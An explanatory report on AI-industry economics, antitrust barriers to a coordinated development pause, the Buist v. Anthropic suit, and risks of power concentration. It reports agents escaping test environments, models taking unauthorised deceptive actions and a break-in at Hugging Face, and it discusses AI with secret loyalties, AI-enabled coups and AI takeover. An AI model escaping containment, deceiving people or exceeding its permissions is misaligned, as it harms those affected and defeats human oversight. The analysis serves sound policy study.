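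Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to develop drugs, signed a royalty contract with Eli Lilly in 2026. Lilly gets exclusive worldwide rights to the potential medicines. In return, Insilico will receive $115 million upfront and could earn up to $2.75 billion in all, plus royalties on sales, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lilly, Insilico Ink Deal on AI Drugs Worth Up to $2.75 Billion* (2026). Insilico can ask for royalties because it is handing over rights to particular drugs, whereas OpenAI mostly sells the use of a general tool.

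Albergotti (2026), in *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work*, predicted that the proposal would fail. There is a good economic reason to agree, at least while several developers sell similar models. Suppose a project needs $5 million worth of AI and has a one-in-twenty chance of producing a drug with total sales of $10 billion. A 1 percent royalty would bring the AI developer $100 million if the drug succeeded, or $5 million on average, the same as the ordinary fee. A drug company that knew its chances were better than that would rather pay the fee, so the companies that chose the royalty would be those with worse prospects. If their chance of success were one in a hundred, the developer would receive only $1 million on average for $5 million worth of AI.

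A developer without close rivals could avoid this problem by refusing to offer an ordinary fee and requiring a share of its customers' profits instead. It could then profit from discoveries in many industries without owning any patents on them, and forcing it to license its own patents would not reduce that income. The income would still depend on its customers' patents. If no human had conceived a drug and other manufacturers could freely copy it, there would be much less revenue to share.

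## The 2026 request for an antitrust exemption to slow AI development

Antitrust law restricts what a dominant company may do alone and forbids competitors from agreeing on how fast they will improve their products. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies publicly supported slowing AI development together, and Anthropic's chief executive asked the US government to make it legal for the companies to discuss this. The Trump administration suspected the companies of trying to protect their lead.

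### From an essay to a lawsuit

In June 2026 Anthropic published an essay about AI systems that could design their own successors. The company said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that a company that paused alone would only change who was in front, and that a useful pause would need several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and check on each other. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American antitrust law might prevent such a pause.

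Members of Congress were already working on an exemption. In June Representative Bob Latta offered one for the annual defence bill in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. On 13 July Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks submitted a similar amendment, which appears in the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026). Ten days later they introduced a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). According to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026), senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill.

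The idea reached a much wider audience on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. He wanted the government to mediate between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption.

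President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy". In mid-September, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety rules and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By early October, the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to build barriers against competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the exemption companies had sought from Congress and regulators as broad, although Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow one.

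On 18 September, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies have already illegally agreed to slow AI development.

### What Section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so a company acting alone can slow its own research. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds outright, or *per se*, without considering the reasons for them, because such agreements almost always hurt customers.

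Agreements to limit output belong with price-fixing in this second group because they have much the same effect. In the earlier patent example, competition between owners of substitutes pushed the price close to zero. If those owners instead agreed to license only 50 units, they could charge 50 without discussing prices.

A pause would limit new models rather than the number of subscriptions. Customers would pay for an old model for longer, and its developer would have less reason to cut the price. A court might therefore treat an agreed pause as an ordinary output limit, however worried the companies were about safety. It might instead apply the rule of reason, because judges have little experience with pauses triggered by dangerous test results and cannot be sure that such pauses nearly always harm customers.

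### The case against the four companies

The complaint, which contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). It alleges that Amodei's essay was the offer and the other executives' replies were the acceptance. The plaintiffs also cite OpenAI policy chief Chris Lehane's confirmation on 15 September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

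The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent. If a court accepts this argument, a company that publicly asks whether a safety agreement is legal will be giving evidence against itself. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

The plaintiffs will have to prove that there was an agreement. Executives can share an opinion about the pace of AI without committing their companies to anything, and public approval of an essay does not establish what each company would stop doing, when, or for how long. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs because it suggests private discussions, but companies can work together on safety tests without delaying a product.

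Harm may be even harder to show. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all released stronger models in October and November, and Anthropic's was cheaper than its predecessor. The plaintiffs could argue that even better models would have come sooner without the agreement, but they would then have to estimate how much sooner.

The suit still matters to company lawyers because of its potential cost. If 20 million subscribers each lost $2 of value a month for a year, the damages would be $480 million, which antitrust law triples to $1.44 billion. The plaintiffs also want an injunction against the alleged agreement.

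### Why safety is a difficult defence

Even under the rule of reason, the companies might not be able to defend a pause by arguing that it made AI safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on members competing on price by arguing that low bids would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, and an industry could not ask a court to decide otherwise.

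The argument for an AI pause is similar, because the companies would tell a judge that competition makes them move dangerously fast. They would do better to defend arrangements that help competition. If all developers used the same safety test, for example, customers could compare models more easily. This benefit would justify the common test, but hardly an agreement to stop work.

Felstead sees some room for a different outcome, because an AI catastrophe could harm huge numbers of people who never bought the product. This differs from a badly designed bridge, though perhaps only in scale, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who did not hire the engineer. No careful lawyer would rely on this argument when the risk is years of litigation against customers and state attorneys general.

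### Four ways to arrange a pause

The most detailed proposal comes from the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, whose work Felstead discusses. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed, its developer would pause and notify the others, which would stop working on similar models. Work would resume once the danger had been investigated and reduced to an agreed level. The legal risk depends on what each party promises and to whom.

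| Arrangement | Risk under Section 1 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone | Low, because there is no agreement | Competitors may carry on |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and orders pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test can stop another's work | A court may treat the contracts as one agreement |
| The companies promise each other to pause | High, because a court may condemn it outright | The features that make it work also prove that it exists |
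| A statute requires every developer to stop at a set level of danger | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Congress has to pass it |

Companies sometimes pause alone. In late September OpenAI announced that it was pausing training for the second time, after its AI agents again escaped a secure test environment, Fortune reported. Such a pause can deal with a fault in one company's system, but it doesn't stop a competitor with the same problem from continuing.

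The auditor's contracts would be legally safer if each company had to pause only when its own model failed the test. One company's result would then not stop another's research, and a similar model with the same dangerous capability should fail anyway. The companies would lose some time, because a competitor could continue until its own test. But if each company signed only on condition that the others did, a court could still find an agreement among them.

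A formal agreement is the most effective private arrangement, but it also carries the most legal risk. It needs clear commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating to work, and a plaintiff could use all of these as evidence. A statutory duty avoids this conflict, but an American statute would not stop a developer in China, and in June Felstead saw no sign that Congress was about to pass one.

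### Does competition punish caution?

Supporters of an exemption argue that each developer would prefer a slower race but would lose too much by slowing down first. Suppose two developers would each earn 50 a year if both raced ahead with a dangerous system and 40 if both paused. If only one paused, it would earn 10 and the other 80. Each would also expect to lose 10 a year from accidents for every developer that raced.

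Each company ends up with 30 if both race and 40 if both pause. If only one pauses, it gets nothing and the other gets 70. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would be better off pausing. A promise to pause is not enough, because either company would gain 30 by secretly breaking it, so they also need a way to check on each other.

The result in this example depends on the numbers. If each company that raced caused accident losses of 50 for every developer, each developer would do better to pause whatever the other did. The argument for an exemption is strongest when companies are worried enough to want a joint pause but not enough to pause alone. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technology, published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training its largest models for six months. Tens of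 thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused.

Antitrust worries have also slowed less drastic cooperation, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026). Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, a safety group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. He testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. He estimated that American models had once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and now led by four to six, partly because of distillation. If several American companies have similar models, a foreign developer can distil whichever one is easiest to reach, so one company's restrictions achieve little. But if the companies agreed to restrict access, they could again appear to be limiting output.

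The article's writers work for the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors. They acknowledge that commercial and personal rivalries may also prevent cooperation. Companies can use fear of antitrust law as an excuse not to cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's publicly released models in 2025 without an exemption. Miller, a lawyer in private practice, argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies had more room for joint safety work than the debate implied. Sharing information about attacks and testing methods probably requires official reassurance more than a change in the law, though an agreed delay probably does require a new law.

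### Would a pause freeze the lead?

Critics fear that the leading companies would use an exemption to keep their lead. Whether they could depends on exactly what they agreed to stop. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another, and both normally progress at the same pace.

- Both stop all development for a year. The leader is still six months ahead, and it has sold the better model for a year without the risk of being overtaken.
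- Both agree not to go beyond the leader's present level. The follower catches up in six months and the lead disappears.
- Both delay only the release of new models. Research continues, and the leader can use its unreleased model to increase its lead.

Only the first and third agreements would entrench the leader, as critics fear. The second would improve competition while it lasted, but the leader has the least reason to accept it. A government that wanted a pause without entrenchment could therefore exempt only agreements that set the same capability limit for everyone and apply it to models used internally as well.

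Customers would still have to wait for better models under any of the three. Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer in *Buist*, objects more broadly that it is dangerous to leave AI safety to private agreements between powerful for-profit companies. Even sincere executives would be choosing the level of risk for everyone else and deciding when to resume development.

### What the Senate bill would permit

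The U.S. Senate bill would protect companies that share information and assistance to deal with six kinds of serious risk, including the use of AI to develop weapons, theft by hostile governments, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself dangerously. It would also protect agreements between companies to delay or limit the release, use, development or testing of AI, if the companies first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction.

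A company that was sued would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of its conduct had another purpose. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop the agreement if the company failed to prove this or if the agreement was likely to increase the overall risk.

These are real safeguards, but they have gaps. The companies need only notify the department, not get its approval. The notices would be secret, and the bill sets no time limit on a pause. Most importantly, once the companies had proved their purpose, the department could not stop the agreement solely because it was greatly harming competition. The test is about purpose, so a leading company that sincerely wanted a pause could pass it even if the pause also made the company rich.

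Senator Jim Banks's office claimed in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) that the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts. In the bill's text, that prohibition applies only to the clause on sharing information, not to the clause on delays and limits. Companies that fixed prices would still struggle to prove that they did so only for safety, but a joint refusal to serve certain customers would be easier to defend. Anthropic already gives weaker help to people building frontier models, partly for safety reasons. Under this bill, all the leading developers could argue that they were entitled to adopt the same rule together.

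The amendment of 13 July in the Congressional Record protected companies that exchanged information or assistance to coordinate a delay, but not the agreement to delay, which the bill of 23 July also protects. The sponsors' announcement presents the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage and does not mention delays. The bill's supporters include Google.

### Narrower ways to allow cooperation

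Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, would rather adapt an existing statute, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss. In the example of 20 million subscribers, the companies would owe $480 million instead of $1.44 billion. But the Act excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead would allow such agreements if they responded to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, and the process was transparent, limited in time and open to review.

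This is a better starting point than the Senate bill, because outsiders could see the agreement and it would have to end. The companies would have less certainty, since they could still be sued and would owe damages if they lost. A company that believed a model could cause a catastrophe might reasonably accept that risk.

Felstead also suggests guidance from the antitrust agencies. They withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, over the dissent of Ferguson, then an ordinary FTC commissioner. The agencies have since asked the public how to replace the guidelines. A company can also ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan, but this often takes months. Guidance would be most useful for joint testing and warnings about attacks, where the companies are probably within the law already. It would not have prevented *Buist*, because private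 plaintiffs and the states don't have to follow federal enforcement policy.

Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many welcomed guidance. One recalled that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that kept out competitors. Another thought the *Professional Engineers* ruling might prevent the agencies from balancing safety against competition at all. A third preferred advance regulation of AI to any private arrangement, since the government would then set the limit and companies would not need to agree on one with each other.

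Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that the companies do not need an exemption from Congress. Federal antitrust law generally permits private conduct that a state has clearly authorised and actively supervises. The state would therefore need officials who can judge when an AI model is too dangerous, and the agreement they supervised would have effects far beyond the state's borders. Neither a state nor Congress can exempt the companies from European competition law.

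### What governments do when security is at stake

The bill's sponsors have a good reason to talk about China, because American governments have repeatedly relaxed antitrust law when they thought national security required it. In 1917 officials pushed competing aircraft makers into a patent pool because they needed planes for the war. In the 1950s the Department of Defense helped Bell delay its antitrust case and keep its equipment business. In 2014 the antitrust agencies announced that the law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyberattacks, and Congress wrote an exemption into law 20 months later.

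Security did not always win. The Department of Defense supported Bell again before the breakup of 1984, but could not prevent it.

In the cases where the argument succeeded, the government wanted companies to produce more, defend themselves better or keep an important supplier intact. A pause would require the government to accept less of a technology that it considers vital to competition with China. The precedents therefore support the bill's provisions on distillation and theft much more than those on delays. A government that feared an American model more than a Chinese one might see this differently, but it could then order the developers to stop without an agreement between them.

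The same argument could protect the leading companies from antitrust remedies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Antitrust and National Security* warns that breakups or orders to share data may have unintended consequences when a few private firms develop technology with military uses. An AI developer that supplied the armed forces could cite that work to argue against remedies, as Bell did. It would be asking the government to leave the industry as it is, which is easier to grant than a pause.

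## What a few dominant developers would mean for AI governance

If a few developers came to dominate AI, their economic power might turn into political power. The argument that this would happen has four premises:

1. Automated research gives a developer a lead that lasts.
2. The lead makes the developer very rich and its services hard to replace.
3. Wealth and dependence give it influence over the government.
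4. AI systems replace the employees, officials and soldiers who might have refused an order or reported an abuse.

In *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar makes a case for all four. She ranks the danger among the most pressing in the world but calls some of the routes to it quite speculative.

### From a research lead to political power

Nobody has shown that a lead in automated research lasts. The leading developers' public models were only a few months apart in November 2026, and Hadshar accepts that the feedback from AI improving AI may be too weak to keep anyone ahead. But even a temporary lead could have lasting effects if the leader used it to change the rules. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a leader could file patents on an unprecedented scale or shape national and international regulation. Patents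 would be slow to obtain because examiners take years to review them. A licensing law could take effect sooner and would still bind rivals after they had caught up technically.

A lead of a given length also matters more when growth is faster. An economy that is a year ahead of another on the same growth path is 19 percent larger if economies double in size every four years, and twice as large if they double every year.

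In the most extreme version of the second premise, one company outgrows the rest of the world. According to Hadshar, no company today earns even 1 percent of the world's income. Suppose a developer reached 1 percent and then grew by 50 percent a year while everybody else grew by 3 percent. It would earn half of the world's income after about 12 years and 99 percent after about 24. But it would have to keep its monopoly throughout, while buying chips and electricity from other companies and selling to customers with a shrinking share of the world's income.

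A developer could matter to a government long before that. Hadshar imagines AI companies paying most of a country's taxes. The government would then have less financial reason to look after its citizens, because it would no longer depend on their work for revenue. This is not inevitable, since Norway stayed a democracy after it grew rich from oil. But Norway's democracy was already stable, and oil did not replace its workers.

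A company can also have power over people without influencing the government. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, calls this private governance, since a company can use its terms of service to decide what research its customers may do. He thinks the risk is greatest when people need a service, cannot easily replace it, cannot see how the company makes decisions and cannot appeal them. By that test, Anthropic's limits on frontier AI research are a fairly mild case, because researchers can still turn to a competitor.

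The events of 2026 give little support to the third premise. The Trump administration dismissed the leading developers' request for an antitrust exemption and tried to drive one of them out of government work, which suggests that the developers did not control the government.

The fourth premise concerns the people whose cooperation powerful organisations have always needed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that a government cannot antagonise its police and soldiers too much, because they can refuse orders or let somebody else overthrow it. Automated forces would weaken both checks. Inside a company, an illegal plan is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. If each person who knows has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 0.6 percent when 100 people know and 77 percent when five know. Colleagues often keep quiet together, so the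 0.6 percent figure is too low, but the gap would still be large.

Staff at AI companies do speak up today. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their competitor, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. AI systems could also refuse illegal orders, and Hadshar wants developers to train them to do so. But the power to refuse would then pass from thousands of people to whoever trains the system.

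### How a small group could seize power

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three things that would help a small group take over a country. AI systems might be loyal to a particular leader instead of the law. They might have secret loyalties that testers fail to find. Or the group might have exclusive access to the most capable systems.

A general who wants to seize power today has to win over other officers and their troops. If much of the army consisted of AI systems that obeyed the head of state, the head of state would not have to persuade anybody. A company executive could also plot to seize power by giving AI systems a secret loyalty to him. His company might train one model this way and use it to build later models, which could inherit the loyalty and end up in the armed forces. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how this could start, with an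 executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to their company's next system.

That starting point is realistic, since developers already use their best models internally before releasing them. The later steps are much less certain. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and an army would have to hand a great deal of force to AI systems before controlling those systems was enough to seize power. Hadshar replies that a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene, and that a war or an arms race could lead governments to automate their forces too quickly.

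The number of developers matters most for detecting secret loyalties in AI models. If several companies have equally capable models, an army can ask one company to test another's model. If one company is far ahead, outsiders may have no tool good enough to find any loyalties it has hidden in its own.

A reader who commented on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, because they could not easily use people to control it at the same time. An AI with its own goals could then keep the power for itself. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one would also make an AI takeover more likely.

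### The case for few developers

Concentration might also make AI safer. A developer with no close rivals has less reason to skimp on safety, and inspectors can visit three companies more easily than thirty. If only a few companies have models that could help someone make a biological weapon, fewer people can misuse or steal them. Hadshar takes these arguments seriously and does not claim to know whether concentration would increase or reduce the other risks from AI overall.

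Suppose each developer has a 1 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophe by accident. With five developers, the chance of at least one catastrophe is almost 5 percent a year. A single developer would be safer unless the lack of competition made it about five times as dangerous. That could happen, because customers and officials would have no rival models to compare with the developer's own, and a government that depended on the developer could hardly order it to stop. The example leaves out deliberate abuse of power, which is the main objection to having only one developer.

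Hadshar adds that the contest to become the sole developer could be more dangerous than ordinary competition, because companies and governments that expected to lose everything would take greater risks. She also thinks that regulation and international agreements could reduce accidents and misuse without a monopoly, and that wider access to AI would help people defend themselves against attacks.

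The strongest argument for concentration is that some capabilities are dangerous, but this supports limiting access more than it supports having few owners. A government could restrict the most dangerous capabilities to a few users, much as Anthropic reserves its Mythos models for vetted partners, and still give courts, auditors and several competing companies a say in how those users employ them.

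AI could make nearly everybody better off than today's rich, and some people might accept a few very powerful owners in return. But as Hadshar notes, people without political power would keep this wealth only as long as the powerful allowed it.

### When the state concentrates power

Government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power, but Hadshar warns that it can make it easier for officials to do so. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought in court over which of them should decide how the military uses AI.

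The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, because it thought that Claude was not reliable enough for such uses and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI.

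On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that could expose the military to spying or sabotage, or he might force it to comply using the Defense Production Act, a law for obtaining essential supplies. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

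In August the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and Anthropic had no secret access to the systems it supplied. It could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it had no technical means of enforcing its two restrictions.

A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a 2018 law on government purchasing. According to the Clearinghouse, the majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job. Because the two rulings concern different laws, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own supply chain even though the wider ban was illegal. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit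 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Nobody disputes that the Pentagon may buy its AI from another company, but the courts disagree about what else it may do to a company that refuses its terms. At a hearing in May, one of the two judges in the majority called Claude "a fundamental black box" and the other worried that it was unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both remarks apply to every large language model, so if they are enough to justify a supply-risk designation, the Pentagon could exclude almost any AI developer that displeased it. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic calls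 this "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the government by arguing that the military cannot plan properly if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. That is a good reason to avoid depending on such a supplier, but it does not explain why Hegseth had to stop other companies from buying Claude for their civilian work. Hegseth himself had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers to choose from.

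Anthropic could not impose its terms because the Pentagon had those other suppliers. Competition between developers protected the Pentagon from one company's veto, but it also removed an obstacle to using AI for mass surveillance. A sole developer would have been in a stronger position to refuse, but the Pentagon would also have had more reason to take control of it, and Hegseth had already named the law he might use to do so.

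Regulation can concentrate power less visibly. In early August the White House and the leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary system under which the government can review a frontier model for up to 30 days before release. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the administration does not plan to publish the rules. Outsiders do not know exactly which models the rules cover or which "trusted partners" get early access to the strongest ones. Under a June order, the head of the National Security Agency decides which models count, and the tests may be secret.

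The rules appear to leave out open-weight models. This spares the developers of those models some work, but they fear that customers will prefer closed models with government approval. They may be wrong, since the review is voluntary and nobody has shown that customers care about it. But open-weight developers cannot prepare for rules they have not read, while their largest competitors have discussed the rules with the White House. Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would put a civilian agency in charge of oversight so that the public could see and question it.

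Owning part of a developer would give a government another kind of power. In August 2025 the United States acquired about a tenth of the chip maker Intel in return for grants it had already promised, and in 2026 there was talk of public stakes in AI developers. A government with such a stake would profit from the developer's monopoly while reviewing its competitors' models and awarding military contracts. The Intel shares came without a board seat, and the government agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Those terms limit political interference but give the public little say in what the company does.

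### Ways to disperse power

Antitrust law is only one way to disperse power over AI. Other proposals would spread different kinds of power, but each would also put someone new in a position they could gain from abusing.

| Proposal | What it would disperse | Who would gain power |
|---|---|---|
| Public computing capacity | The means to run large experiments | The agency that allocates computing time |
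| A duty to give qualified researchers access | The use and study of the best models | Whoever decides which researchers qualify |
| Outside audits of internal models | Knowledge of what developers have built | The auditors, and officials who can act on their findings |
| Broad ownership or profit sharing | Income | Whoever votes the shares or runs the fund |
| A joint international project | Control of the most advanced research | Member governments and the project's managers |

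**Public computing capacity.** If chips limit research more than access to models does, public computing would give outsiders what they most lack. Marciniak argues that universities need it to check companies' claims, and that relying on the companies' free cloud services can steer research towards topics that suit them. The US National Science Foundation began lending computing power to AI researchers in a 2024 pilot programme, but it did not avoid this problem, because some of that power came from Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies. Public capacity of this size can support independent research on safety but cannot produce a competitor to the leading developers. Hadshar also suggests building data centres in democracies other than the United States, so that a single government could not control most of the world's AI.

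**Access for researchers.** The European Union already requires the largest online platforms to give approved researchers data to study the risks the platforms create. National regulators approve the researchers, so the platforms cannot pick friendly ones. AI developers have mostly given access to their models voluntarily, and they choose who gets it. A legal duty to give access would need published criteria and a right of appeal, or the regulator could favour some researchers as a company can. Where a model is too dangerous to share widely, Hadshar would give access to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors.

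**Outside audits.** Audits cost far less than building a public competitor, and they have already found problems. Nolan reports that Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions by two leading models against real people and organisations during tests in July 2026, including deceptive emails and fake identities. The institute had given the models internet access and turned off some safeguards. But the American review happens shortly before release, so it may miss models that companies keep for their own research. OpenAI's researchers traced a break-in at Hugging Face to agents that were testing an unreleased model. Audits would have to begin when a company first uses a model internally. They would also need more than one auditor, since a single government office could hide its findings or use the model itself.

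**Ownership and profit sharing.** Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. The payments spread income but give residents no vote on how oil companies behave. OpenAI made a voluntary commitment to share profits in 2019, when it capped its investors' returns and promised everything above the cap to its non-profit parent. It abolished the cap in 2025, and the non-profit received about a quarter of the shares instead. That stake is valuable, but the change shows how easily a company can revise such a promise once large profits look possible. A tax or a public fund with its own legal protection would be harder to undo.

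One precedent for a joint international AI project is CERN, the physics laboratory that European governments have run together since 1954 and that publishes its results. But its members do not expect to use particle physics against each other, whereas advanced AI has obvious military uses, so nuclear weapons are a closer precedent. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority over atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working.

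A joint AI project would put the most advanced research in one place and divide control over it, so its voting rules would matter a great deal, but they might not be enough to keep control divided. In a fictional scenario by Hadshar, officials and executives share control of a national AI project. The leading company has only three of the nine seats on the project's council, but it also supplies the AI systems that advise the other members, and those systems subtly favour the company. Governments in a joint project would therefore need advisers, human or AI, that do not come from the developer they oversee.
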